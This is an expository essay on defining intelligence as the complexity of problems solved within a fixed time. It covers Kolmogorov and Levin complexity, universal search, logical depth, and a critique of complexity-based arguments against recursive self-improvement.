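# Measuring intelligence by the complexity of problems solved within a fixed time

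## What the definition says and the ideas it needs

General intelligence is the ability to deal with many kinds of problems, rather than skill at one kind. Psychologists usually measure it by comparing people with other people. An IQ of 100, for example, is the average score of the population. This works poorly for an animal or a computer program, which doesn't belong to such a population. One proposal avoids the comparison by giving a solver (the person, animal or program being tested) problems of rising complexity and a fixed time limit. The solver's score is the complexity of the most complex problems it reliably solves within that limit.

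A test of this kind consists of a supply of problems, a scale of complexity, a way to check answers and a clock. The supply has to be practically endless, since a solver could otherwise memorise the answers. "Reliably" has to mean reaching some threshold, say nine successes out of ten at a given level, because a single correct answer could be a lucky guess. Lucky guesses are less likely when answers are longer. A blind guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time, while a blind guess at an answer forty bits long (a bit is a single 0 or 1) is right about once in a trillion tries.

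Another version of the definition fixes the problem and measures how long the solver takes. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) mostly use this version, judging what a system has learned by how much sooner it reaches a solution. Both versions depend on how much time a given solver needs at each level of complexity. Fixing the time has the practical advantage that a solver who never finishes the hard problem still gets a score.

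Both the difficulty of problems and a limit on time appear in earlier definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered about seventy definitions, most of which leave time out. For the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, intelligence was just the ability to solve hard problems. A few AI researchers included a limit. The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote of "the ability to use optimally limited resources – including time – to achieve goals". Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum preferred "the power to rapidly find an adequate solution" in what looks like an immense space of possibilities. The AI researcher Omohundro (2011), in *What is intelligence?*, justified a limit on the grounds that many tasks that seem to need intelligence become easy with unlimited computation.

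The complexity half of the definition comes from psychologists who regard intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. On their view, the most complex questions need the most intelligence, so a formal measure of complexity would give a formal test of intelligence. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) say that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin was perhaps the first to suggest building such a test.

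### Checkable problems

A score means little unless the tester can tell right answers from wrong ones, so the proposal uses checkable problems, whose answers anyone can verify quickly even if finding one is slow. Smith (2006), in *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (abbreviated version)*, gives the example of finding a factor of 9797. Multiplying 97 by 101 confirms the answer in one line, but finding the pair means trying one divisor after another. Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, points out that Sudoku and jigsaw puzzles are also easier to check than to solve. Computer scientists call this class of problems NP. A problem is in NP if a computer can recognise a correct solution in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length *n*, such as *n*². Trying every candidate can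 take 2ⁿ steps, which grows far faster.

*Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (Smith, 2006), the full version of the same work, shows how such a test might run with a Rubik's cube. A program scrambles the cube with *D* random moves, the solver returns a list of *M* moves, and a second program applies them to the cube. If they restore it, the solver scores 12*D*/(1 + *M*), rounded up, so shorter solutions earn more. Otherwise it scores zero. *D* is a rough scale of complexity, but it applies only to cubes, and a test of general intelligence needs a scale that covers every kind of problem.

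Smith requires that answers be quick to check because otherwise a tester could not defend the marks to a sceptic, and might not be able to produce them at all. This requirement excludes much of what intelligent people do, including two of Smith's own examples, composing a good tune and designing flood protection for a city. Legg and Hutter object, in their survey of tests, that a practical convenience has no place in a definition. Their example doesn't support the objection, since it imagines agents that learn to solve NP problems, which Smith's test already uses. But the objection is still reasonable, because a reader who thinks that writing a tune takes a different ability from solving the cube will not accept the score as a measure of intelligence as a whole.

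### Kolmogorov complexity

The usual candidate for a general scale comes from algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of its shortest description. Defining that length precisely requires two ideas, the program and the universal machine.

A program is a list of instructions, written as a string of bits, that a machine carries out. The standard mathematical model of such a machine is the Turing machine. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes it as an endless tape of cells, a head that scans one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. At each step, the machine writes a symbol, blanks the cell, or moves one cell left or right. It halts when no rule applies. A time budget is a limit on the number of steps.

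An ordinary Turing machine does one job. A universal machine reads the rules of any other machine as part of its input and imitates that machine, so it can run any program, given enough time and memory. Universality is common. Bédard's examples include the programming language Python and the video game Minecraft, and a person following rules with pencil and paper is also universal.

The Kolmogorov complexity *K* of an object *x* is then the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a universal machine *U* print *x* and stop:

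$$K(x) = \min\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the length of the program *p*. How long the program runs makes no difference to *K*. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic information theory*, contrasts two strings of 64 bits:

```
0101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101010101
1100100001100001110111101110110011111010010000100101011110010110
```

The upper string is 01 repeated 32 times. A short loop can print it, and the longer such a string is, the more the loop saves. According to *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012), describing *n* repetitions takes about log₂ *n* bits plus a fixed overhead, so a million repetitions need only about twenty bits plus that overhead. The lower string has no visible pattern. Hutter writes that its only simple description is presumably the string itself, which would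 make its complexity about 64 bits.

Most strings resemble the lower one. There are 2⁶⁴ strings of 64 bits but fewer than 2⁵⁴ programs shorter than 54 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program that saves more than ten bits. *Around Kolmogorov complexity* (2015) gives the general theorem that incompressible strings exist at every length and that the fraction of strings more than *c* bits short of incompressibility is below 2⁻ᶜ.

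*K* depends on the choice of universal machine, because an operation that takes one instruction in one language may take fifty in another. The dependence is bounded, though, because any program for machine A also runs on machine B with a translator in front of it. The translator's length is the same for every object, so the two values of *K* differ by at most a constant. For long objects the constant hardly matters, but *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* warns that it can be very large and can distort the values for short strings. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the same one of Hutter's strings is simpler on both machines. This makes *K* awkward to use in an intelligence test, whose problems have to be short enough for a person to read.

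A worse difficulty is that no program can compute *K*. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) proves this by adapting Berry's paradox, in which "the smallest number that no short phrase describes" is itself a short phrase describing that number. Suppose some program did compute *K*. A second program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This second program needs only the *K*-calculator, a loop and the number one million, perhaps ten thousand bits altogether. It would therefore print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. If the calculator makes the second program too long for this, a higher threshold restores the argument, because even a huge number takes few bits to write.

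Running all the short programs to see which ones print the object doesn't work either, because some run forever and no general method can tell those from slow ones. We can only find upper bounds on *K*. Any program that prints the object shows that *K* is at most that program's length. Hutter can therefore only presume that the lower string is random, because failing to find a pattern doesn't rule one out. Levin complexity, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, is computable and so avoids this problem.

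### Why the clock matters

Without a time limit, a solver can try the possible answers in order of length (0, 1, 00, 01 and so on), check each one and stop at the first that passes. If the problem has a finite answer, the search will reach it. The method takes a few lines of code and no understanding of the problem, and every universal machine can run it. Every universal machine can therefore solve every checkable problem that has a finite answer, so on these problems a cheap laptop with enough memory would score the same as the best mathematician. This does not hold for problems without an answer, because the search never ends.

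Achille and Soatto similarly point out that a system could prove any provable theorem by trying every possible proof, without studying mathematics. They call systems that succeed by brute force "savants" and conclude that intelligent behaviour should mean success per unit of time or computation.

A time limit separates blind search from better methods because the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit. A solver that checks a million candidates a second needs at most about 13 days to try all 1.1 trillion 40-bit strings, but up to about 36,500 years to try all 60-bit strings. In one hour it makes 3.6 billion checks, enough for every 31-bit string but not every 32-bit string, so blind search limited to one hour scores about 31 bits. A solver that checks at the same rate and reliably finds 45-bit answers must have some way of skipping most of the candidates, which is the ability the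 score is supposed to detect.

In a 1956 letter to the mathematician John von Neumann, which Aaronson recounts, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the problem of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. A computer can always decide this by searching all 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but at *n* = 1,000 the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search ends. Gödel wanted to know whether a much faster method exists. The modern form of his question is the unsolved P versus NP problem, which concerns whether every problem with quickly checkable answers also has a quick method for finding them.

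In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with a proof that a computer checked in the language Lean. The hypothesis concerned satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. It held that the worst case takes exponential time. Cook (2026) calls it false in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider examined the statement in Lean, though not the proof itself, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound that is still below exponential. For large enough formulas, then, a method exists that beats exponential search even in the worst case. But Szeider also calculated that the better of the two algorithms in OpenAI's paper is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer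 than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in any computer's memory. The refutation therefore changes nothing at the sizes an intelligence test could use. It also does not establish that P equals NP, as the newsletter Popular AI (2026) notes in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*.

Memory needs a limit as well as time. The philosophers Ned Block and John Searle imagined a machine that passes tests by looking up each answer in a gigantic table, which takes very little time. Smith replies that the table would not fit in the universe, and ranks the limit on memory above the limit on time. A table covering every possible 300-bit problem would indeed need about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A large supply of fresh problems therefore achieves most of what an explicit memory limit would.

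### Steps or seconds

A tester can state the time budget in computing steps or in seconds. With a budget in steps, every solver gets the same number of operations and a faster chip gives no advantage, so the score reflects the method. With a budget in seconds, the hardware also affects the score, and people disagree about whether a solver deserves credit for its hardware. For blind search, each doubling of speed adds only one bit, so a machine a thousand times as fast as the one above raises the one-hour score from 31 bits to 41.

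A better method can gain much more. Aaronson estimates that trying all possible divisors of an *n*-digit number takes about 2ⁿ steps. The fastest known factoring method takes roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of *n*. Making the number eight times as long multiplies the first exponent by eight but only doubles the second.

Steps are hard to count, though they look like the cleaner unit, because the exact number depends on details such as whether a Turing machine has one tape or two. Only coarse distinctions, like the one between polynomial and exponential time, stay the same on nearly any machine. For language models, Achille and Soatto use the number of tokens (word fragments) a model writes on the way to its answer as a rough measure of how much computation it uses. They say this holds for a given model on given hardware. A token from a large model takes more arithmetic than a token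 from a small one, so 10,000 tokens is more computation for the large model.

A person's computing steps are almost impossible to count. Smith's crude upper bound for the brain multiplies the number of synapses (the connections between nerve cells), somewhere between 10¹² and 10¹⁵, by 400 signals a second. That estimate spans a factor of a thousand, or ten bits of blind search, even without the uncertainty about how many computing steps each signal equals. Tests of people therefore measure time in seconds instead of steps.

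Smith compares competing programs "on the same hardware", where measuring time in seconds or in steps gives nearly the same result. A person and a program cannot run on the same hardware, so comparing their times in seconds always includes the difference between a brain and a chip.

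## Why program length measures what is known and not what can be done

One could measure a solver program's intelligence by its Kolmogorov complexity, without setting it any problems. Few people have proposed this outright, and the idea mostly appears as a premise in an argument against recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which an AI system rewrites itself to be more intelligent and then uses the added intelligence to rewrite itself again. The argument is that a program with no outside input cannot raise its own Kolmogorov complexity, so it cannot make itself more intelligent.

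The first half of this claim is nearly true. The main objection to the second half is that *K* measures only declarative knowledge, the information that a system holds or that its code and data logically determine. It leaves out procedural knowledge, the ability to produce an answer by a method that finishes in the time available.

### What a closed program can gain

Take a program *p* that runs with no input and no source of random numbers. Anyone who has *p* can reconstruct the whole contents of its memory after *t* steps by running it and stopping at step *t*. A description of those contents, $s_t$, therefore needs only *p*, the number *t* and a short instruction for combining them. The number takes about log₂ *t* bits to write, so

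$$K(s_t) \le K(p) + \log_2 t + c$$

where *c* is a constant that does not depend on *p* or *t*. (The formula leaves out a few bits that mark where one part of the description ends and the next begins.) A trillion steps can add about 40 bits. A computer that had taken a billion steps a second since the Big Bang could have added fewer than 90. If the program stops by itself and prints a result, even the logarithm disappears, because *p* already settles when to stop.

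In the 2008 blog post *Complexity and Intelligence*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a program that simulates the evolution of 10⁴⁴ organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and prints the winner of their competition. The winner's biology may be very intricate, but its Kolmogorov complexity is no higher than the length of the program.

People sometimes state the bound as a flat prohibition. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, a mailing-list message, Mahoney (2008) listed among the arguments against self-improvement that "A Turing machine cannot output a machine of greater algorithmic complexity". McCabe (2008) replied by quoting a counterexample from Peter de Blanc, another member of the list. In it, a machine builds a copy of itself with a model number one higher, and each copy does the same. The series never ends or repeats, but only finitely many machines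 are as simple as the first one or simpler, so some machine in the series must build one more complex than itself. The increase is tiny, because describing the millionth machine takes only the description of the first plus the number one million, which adds about 20 bits.

Mahoney later proved a version of the bound for programs that write their own successors. Yampolskiy summarises the definitions in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. A goal is a function that gives every output a numerical score. A program has that goal if its score keeps rising, without maximum, as it gets more running time. Roughly, one program improves on another if it scores higher in the same number of steps. A self-improving program *P*₁ writes an improved program *P*₂, which writes an improved program *P*₃, and so on without end. Since anyone can reconstruct *Pₙ* from *P*₁ and the number *n*, the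 complexity of *Pₙ* grows no faster than log *n*.

Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice. That is right if knowledge means information that the first program did not already determine. But Mahoney measures improvement by the score reached in a given time, and his definitions allow the programs to keep improving forever. The millionth program may contain only about 20 bits of information that the first did not and still score far higher after an hour. So the theorem's limit on complexity does not show that performance is limited.

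Two days after announcing a draft of the work in September 2008, Mahoney conceded that the definitions do not distinguish a self-improving program from an ordinary one that would do better if it ran for longer (quoted in Denis, 2008).

### Whether complexity brings intelligence

The bound supports a conclusion about intelligence only if a more intelligent program has to be more complex. One defence of this premise uses the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program ever stops and is insoluble in general. A program that solves it for every program up to *N* bits long must have a complexity of at least *N* minus a small constant. It can therefore seem that a system can extend the range of problems it solves only by raising its complexity.

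Yudkowsky calls this inference a non sequitur. The theorem sets an upper limit on what a program of a given complexity can do, and nearly all programs do far less. Added complexity need not help at all: "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too." Copying the results of a million coin tosses onto a solver's disk adds about a million bits of complexity. A closed program would need something like 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps to gain as much, but the coin tosses don't make the solver any better at mathematics.

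A very short program can also produce great ability. Yudkowsky imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe, in which life evolves and a civilisation spreads across the galaxies and does science for an immense time. Everything the civilisation learns follows from those 400 bits. A single human brain has a much higher complexity, because picking out one particular brain from all the possible ones takes a great many bits, but the civilisation would surely be better at mathematics. The 400-bit figure is a guess, and some readers of the post objected that specifying the starting state of a universe might take far more, but the example only requires the program to be shorter than a description of one brain.

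A Twitter user called Anton made a more careful version of the argument in 2023. Let *p*₁ be the shortest program that predicts the world to a certain accuracy. A program *p*₂ that predicts better also reaches that accuracy, so it cannot be shorter than *p*₁, and Anton takes it to be longer. But *p*₁ cannot write a program more complex than itself, so it cannot write *p*₂.

*Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a blog post replying to the thread, denies that better predictors are generally more complex. A fairly short program can specify an ideal reasoner that starts from very general expectations and updates them correctly, if we ignore how long the program would run. A reasoner that makes mistakes can need a much longer program, because a full description has to include every mistake. One commenter gave the example of a ball thrown on the Moon. A program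 that stores a hundred measured positions and draws straight lines between them is longer and less accurate than one that computes a parabola from the ball's starting position, its velocity and the Moon's gravity.

Another commenter defended Anton's logic by noting that *p*₁ is assumed to be the shortest program for its accuracy. That is fair, but it greatly weakens the conclusion. An AI system that people write is very unlikely to be the shortest program that performs as well as it does, so the argument would not apply to it.

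### Two solvers with the same length

The objection about procedural knowledge applies even if a tester gets around these replies by removing all the random bits and needless mistakes from a solver before measuring its length.

The axioms of arithmetic fit on one page. A short program can hold them, together with the rules of logic, and list every theorem that follows by going through all possible proofs. In the declarative sense the program has all of these theorems from the start, because its code determines them. But a particular theorem may come up only after more steps than any computer will ever take. A second program that has spent years proving lemmas (intermediate results that help to prove others) and keeps a large library of them will reach many theorems far sooner. Its file may be millions of bits longer, but its Kolmogorov complexity is almost the same, because the short program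 could have generated the library by itself.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post illustrated this with Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians took more than three centuries to prove it. Consider a program that tries every string of symbols in order and prints the first one that is a valid proof of the theorem. The program is tiny, so the proof it prints has a very low Kolmogorov complexity, lower than that of the blog post's text. The commenter pointed out that a mathematician who saw this proof would still find it extremely complicated, even after hearing that a short program had produced it. The comment was about whether *K* matches the ordinary meaning of "simple", but it applies equally to intelligence, because finding the proof within a lifetime is a far greater achievement than having the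 program.

Measuring what a solver does, instead of its code, doesn't solve the problem if the measure ignores time. A program that factors numbers by trying every divisor computes the same function as one that uses the fastest known method. The shortest program for that function is no longer than the few lines of the slow method, so the extra code and mathematics that the fast method needs add nothing to the function's complexity.

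In the exchange with Mahoney, Denis says that in the most common kind of programming problem, a small program already specifies the solution but would take an infeasible amount of time or memory to run. The programmer has to convert it into a program that can run on the available resources. Denis proposes solving problems in general by finding the shortest program for the problem, then finding and running a program that has the same function and fits the resources. Both programs contain the same declarative knowledge, and finding the second one supplies the procedural knowledge.

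A commenter in the 2023 exchange, who thought that Anton's main mistake was to ignore running time, gave the clearest example. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. The versions after one game of self-play and after 10²⁰ games have essentially the same Kolmogorov complexity, because their source code differs only in the four or so characters that give the number of games. But the version with more practice is clearly better for someone who wants "to play Go right now". Even at a billion games a second, 10²⁰ games would take more than 3,000 years. A solver with only the source code would have to play them all before it could make an expert move, while a solver with the trained network could make one immediately.

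The example depends on where AlphaZero gets the random numbers that vary its practice games. If a fixed formula generates them from a short starting number, the commenter's claim holds. If they come from a physical source, such as electrical noise, the trained network depends on events that the source code doesn't determine, and its complexity could be much higher. We expect it would play about equally well either way, so the extra bits would be another bucket of random bits, and a tester could learn nothing about skill from them.

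Stating a time budget also refutes an argument that self-improvement is logically impossible. Yampolskiy presents it as a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program *R*₁ cannot solve problem *X*. If it modifies itself and then solves *X*, the modification was part of its solution, so *R*₁ could solve *X* after all. Yudkowsky dismisses this kind of reasoning as the "Einstein's mother must have been one heck of a physicist" sophistry. The argument fails because it ignores how long the solution takes. Suppose that *R*₁ fails to solve *X* in an hour, spends a week rewriting itself as *R*₂, and that *R*₂ then solves *X* in ten minutes. *R*₁ could solve *X* in a week and ten minutes but not in an hour, so there is no contradiction. *R*₂ can solve *X* within an hour, so it scores higher on a test with a one-hour limit.

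### Where the distinction comes from

The words "declarative" and "procedural" come from older debates about people and computer programs. In the 1940s, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and argued that knowing how takes more than knowing additional facts. Someone can learn all the maxims of good chess and still play badly. Ryle also argued that if playing well always meant consulting a maxim first, there would be an infinite regress, because a player can consult a maxim well or badly, and consulting it well would require another maxim.

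In the 1970s, the computer scientist Terry Winograd described a similar dispute within AI. Some researchers stored knowledge as facts and used general reasoning methods to draw conclusions from them. Others wrote the knowledge directly into procedures for particular tasks. A fact is easy to add and can serve many purposes, whereas a specialised procedure can avoid a lot of searching. The psychologist John Anderson included both kinds of knowledge in ACT, a theory of human thought in which a beginner slowly interprets facts from memory at each step, and practice converts them into rules that apply directly. For example, a learner driver may recite the steps for changing gear at first, but later change gear without reciting them.

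These terms are used more loosely in the objection to *K*. In this looser sense, a student who has learned the axioms of arithmetic has declarative knowledge of every theorem, even those that would take far too long to prove. We would not ordinarily say that the student knows them all, but *K* can count as a measure of knowledge only in this sense, because it ignores the time needed to derive a theorem from the axioms.

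It isn't clear who first raised this objection. McCabe came close to it in June 2008, in the reply that quotes de Blanc, by writing that *K* "isn't really what we care about". McCabe's example was that the complexity of a billion PCs is not vastly different from that of one PC, while their potential for thinking is. If the machines are identical, specifying that there are a billion of them adds only about 30 bits. McCabe doesn't use the words "declarative" or "procedural", and the example concerns the amount of computation rather than the method, but the complaint is the same, that *K* doesn't measure what a system can get done.

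### What a solver has to store

Program length still has some bearing on ability, because some facts cannot be derived from the solver's other information, however long it runs. The commenter who gave the AlphaZero example conceded this to Anton. If someone tosses a coin and hides the result, neither the solver nor a more intelligent successor it builds can work out how the coin landed.

A solver's complexity is an upper limit on how many bits of underivable facts it can supply. For example, a telephone directory of a million random ten-digit numbers contains about 33 million bits. If a solver can give any number in the directory when asked, a short program can ask it for each entry in turn and print the whole directory. The solver and the program together then describe the directory, so their combined length must be at least the directory's Kolmogorov complexity, which is about 33 million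 bits. Because the program is short, the solver must account for nearly all of that length. A solver full of random junk will supply fewer useful facts than its complexity allows.

People seem to get most of their information from outside. Mahoney estimates that a human brain can learn about 10⁹ bits of knowledge, while the genetic information that produces it is only about 10⁷ bits. If those figures are roughly right, and if most of the learned bits do not follow from the others, an adult brain that has learned this much got about 99 percent of its information through the senses. Outside input also limits how far the closed-system argument applies in practice. As McCabe noted, any real device receives input of enormous complexity, so a bound on programs without input doesn't apply to it.

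A theorem that Shane Legg proved in 2006 extends the point from storing facts to learning. He considered programs that read an endless sequence of bits one at a time and predict the next bit. Such a predictor learns a sequence if, from some point on, all its predictions are right. The complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Legg proved that a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least *n* minus a constant.

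The proof builds a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one a given predictor predicts. A program that prints this sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant number of bits more complex than the predictor. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must have a complexity above *n*, so the predictor's own complexity cannot be far below *n*. Therefore no short program learns everything, and a predictor must be longer to learn all sequences up to a higher complexity.

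This is the best support for treating length as a measure of ability, but it applies only to predictors that learn *every* sequence up to some level of complexity. A simple predictor can still learn many complex sequences. For example, a sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever has a complexity of about a million. A predictor that always predicts 0 learns it, since it makes no mistakes after the first million bits.

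A predictor can also be long enough and still be too slow to use. Legg showed that there are predictors only slightly longer than the minimum. The predictor he constructed stores *h*, the number of programs up to *n* bits long that print endless sequences. To make a prediction, it runs all the programs up to that length side by side until *h* of them have printed enough bits, and then copies the next bit from one whose output matches the sequence so far. The number *h* takes about *n* bits to write, and the predictor has to store it because no general method can calculate it. The rest of the predictor is a brute-force search, and the time it takes to make a prediction can grow faster with *n* than any computable function.

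A reader of Yudkowsky's post described a similar program for the halting problem. Yudkowsky had written that he would "drop dead of shock" if a Turing machine with 500 rules-table entries, or states, solved the halting problem for all machines with up to 50. The reader's construction does much better, at least for programs measured in bits. Among all the programs of up to *N* bits that eventually stop, one runs the longest. A solver only slightly longer than *N* bits can store that program, run it, and count its steps. Any other program of up to *N* bits that is still running after that many steps will never stop. The solver's code therefore determines the answer to every halting question up to *N* bits, which makes its declarative knowledge about as great as its length allows. Its procedural knowledge is close to nil, because for any sizeable *N* the stored program would take longer to run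 than the universe will last. No general method could identify the right program to store, either.

Legg's theorem also covers sequences that take arbitrarily long to compute. If each bit has to appear within a fixed number of steps *T*, a short predictor is enough. It can try every program up to *n* bits, allow each one an average of *T* steps per bit, and copy the next bit from the first one whose output matches the sequence so far. This predictor stores little more than the numbers *n* and *T*, and it eventually learns every sequence that a program of up to *n* bits can print at that speed. But for *n* = 60 it has about two billion billion programs to try. So for sequences that a real process could generate in a reasonable time, the difficulty is the time the search takes, not the length of the predictor.

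Leaving time out does make sense for some questions. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, asks whether a learning machine can reach a level from which it can improve without limit. Hall deliberately keeps this question separate from processor speed, because "a difference in speed does not imply a difference in ultimate function". Chimpanzees, Hall writes, will never create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it. That claim, like an upper limit such as Legg's, is about what a system could ever do. But Hall also considers a human-level program that runs a thousand times as fast as a person and could take a college course in ten minutes, and finds it difficult not to regard it as "strictly more powerful than human".

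A test with a time limit measures what a solver can do before time runs out, and on checkable problems *K* does not measure that. Blind search takes only a few lines of code, so even a very short program can eventually solve every solvable problem on the test. The length of a solver's program limits how many independent facts it can contain, such as the contents of a directory or the results of an experiment. How soon it reaches the answer depends on its method and on the results it has already worked out and stored. Levin complexity and the related idea of logical depth account for this by counting running time, and a theorem by Achille and Soatto equates the information a solver has learned with the time it saves.

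## Counting running time as well as program length

Levin complexity, *Kt*, charges a program for its running time as well as its length, at a rate of one bit for every doubling of the time. For an object *x*,

$$Kt(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) + \log_2 \mathrm{time}(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

where time(*p*) is the number of steps that the program *p* takes to print *x* on the universal machine *U*. Levin, in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), a paper that first appeared in 1984, gives an equivalent definition with natural logarithms.

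Suppose the two best programs for some string are a 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps and a 10-bit program that takes a billion. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, and adding this to the first program's length gives about 30 bits. The logarithm of a billion is about 30, so the total for the second program is about 40 bits. The string's *K* is 10 bits, because *K* doesn't include running time. Its *Kt* is about 30 bits, the total for the longer program.

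*Kt* is computable because it counts running time. Any string of *n* bits has a program that simply contains the string and prints it, with a combined score for length and time of about *n* + log₂ *n* bits plus a constant. A shorter program can score lower only if it finishes within a definite number of steps, so we can run every shorter program up to its limit and then stop, without knowing whether it would ever halt.

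*Kt* also penalizes the tiny program that finds a proof of Fermat's last theorem by trying every string of symbols. If the shortest proof is a million bits long, the program must try at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings. The logarithm of that number is a million bits, so blind search has no lower a *Kt* than writing the proof out in full.

### Universal search

The logarithm comes from universal search, Levin's method for solving any problem whose solutions can be checked. Hutter introduces the method with two algorithms. Someone who doesn't know which is faster can run both side by side at half speed, and will wait at most twice as long as the faster one needs alone. Universal search does this with all programs. There are infinitely many, so they can't have equal shares of the time, and a program *p* of length *l* = ℓ(*p*) gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of it.

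An ordinary computer can imitate this by working in rounds, as in the version that *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) sets out:

1. Start with a budget of *t* = 2 steps.
2. Take each program *p* of up to log₂ *t* bits and run it from the beginning for *t* × 2⁻ˡ steps.
3. Check anything the programs print, and stop if an answer is correct.
4. Otherwise double *t* and go back to step 2.

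A round takes at most *t* steps if the programs are coded so that none is the beginning of another. If each bit is chosen by tossing a coin, the chance of producing a given program of *l* bits is 2⁻ˡ. At most one program can come up, so these chances add up to at most one, and so do the shares of time.

A program finishes in the first round that gives it enough steps, which means that *t* has to reach 2ˡ × time(*p*). Here the time includes checking the answer. Since *t* doubles, that round's budget is less than twice what the program needed, and all the earlier rounds together cost less than that last one. The whole search therefore takes fewer than

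$$4 \times 2^{\ell(p)} \times \mathrm{time}(p)$$

steps. The base-2 logarithm of this is ℓ(*p*) + log₂ time(*p*) + 2, so *Kt* is the logarithm of the search time, give or take a constant. One extra bit of length halves a program's share, and doubling its running time doubles the steps it needs. Either change doubles the length of the search, which is why they cost the same.

In the example above, the 20-bit program finishes in round 30, when the budget is 2³⁰ steps and the program's share is 1,024. The 10-bit program doesn't finish until round 40, so the search finds the longer program about a thousand times sooner.

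The program *p* can be a general method, such as one that factors numbers. Its length doesn't depend on the number being factored, so universal search is slower than that method by at most a constant factor. This holds for every method, including those that nobody has discovered. Levin states this as an optimality theorem: trying candidates in order of increasing *Kt* is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor.

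This makes *Kt* a natural measure of a problem's difficulty. Difficulty is the *Kt* of the answer for a program that receives the problem as input, because the solver also gets to read the problem. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, uses this measure to calculate the difficulty of sequence problems, and notes that the computation a search needs grows exponentially with the number of bits.

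Lu and Oliveira (2022), in *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how closely *Kt* follows search time, using the task of producing a prime number exactly *n* bits long without random numbers. The fastest proven method they knew of took about 2ⁿᐟ² steps. Its program has a fixed length, and stating *n* takes about log₂ *n* bits, so the prime it prints has a *Kt* of roughly *n*/2, or 500 bits for a 1,000-bit prime. If some prime of each length had a much lower *Kt*, universal search would find one correspondingly faster. The 500 bits are only an upper limit. In practice, testing one 1,000-bit number after another soon finds a prime, but mathematicians could not prove that the gaps between primes are always short enough for this to work.

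### Other ways of counting time

The simplest alternative is a fixed time limit. Lu and Oliveira define $K^t(x)$ as the length of the shortest program that prints *x* within *t* steps, where *t* may depend on the length of *x*. With a limit of 10,000 steps, the string in the example has a complexity of 20 bits, because the 10-bit program doesn't finish in time. With a limit of 10 billion steps, that program does finish, so the complexity is 10 bits. AIXItl, a theoretical agent, also sets separate limits on program length and running time.

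A fixed time limit, like that of a test, measures how much a solver has to know to produce the answer in time, but not how hard that knowledge is to find. Under a limit of a billion steps, a 20-bit program scores 20 whether it takes a thousand steps or the full billion, though universal search would need a million times as long to find the slower one. *Kt* includes this difference. It equals the lowest value of $K^t(x)$ + log₂ *t* over all possible time limits *t*.

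Estimating $K^t$ is probably hard as well. Lu and Oliveira report a theorem by Liu and Pass that, when the time limit is a fixed polynomial, estimating $K^t$ for random strings is hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography depends on them. So if encryption is secure, a tester can't expect to quickly work out the complexity of an arbitrary string, and does better to start with a known program and make the problem from it.

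Charles Bennett's *logical depth* measures how much computation must have gone into producing an object. *What increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012) defines an object as having depth *d* at a significance of *s* bits if every program that prints it in fewer than *d* steps is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. A random string is shallow because the program that just prints it is fast and cannot be shortened. The string 010101… is also shallow, since a short loop prints it quickly. A deep object has a short description, but deriving the object from that description takes a long time.

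The allowance of *s* bits is there because a small change in program length can change running time enormously. Judged by its shortest program alone, the string in our example would seem to need a billion steps, but a program ten bits longer produces it in a thousand. *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs* describes a far more extreme case, a sequence of strings whose depth, at suitably chosen allowances, rises faster than any computable function but no longer does so after a small change in the allowances.

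Depth distinguishes an expert solver from a beginner better than *Kt* does, if there is no shortcut to computing the trained solver, because depth counts the steps themselves and *Kt* counts only their logarithm. For example, suppose a version of AlphaZero has played 10²⁰ games against itself, using random numbers from a fixed formula. Printing its trained network by repeating all the games takes 10²⁰ times as long as printing the network after one game, but this adds only about 66 bits to *Kt*, which hardly separates the two networks.

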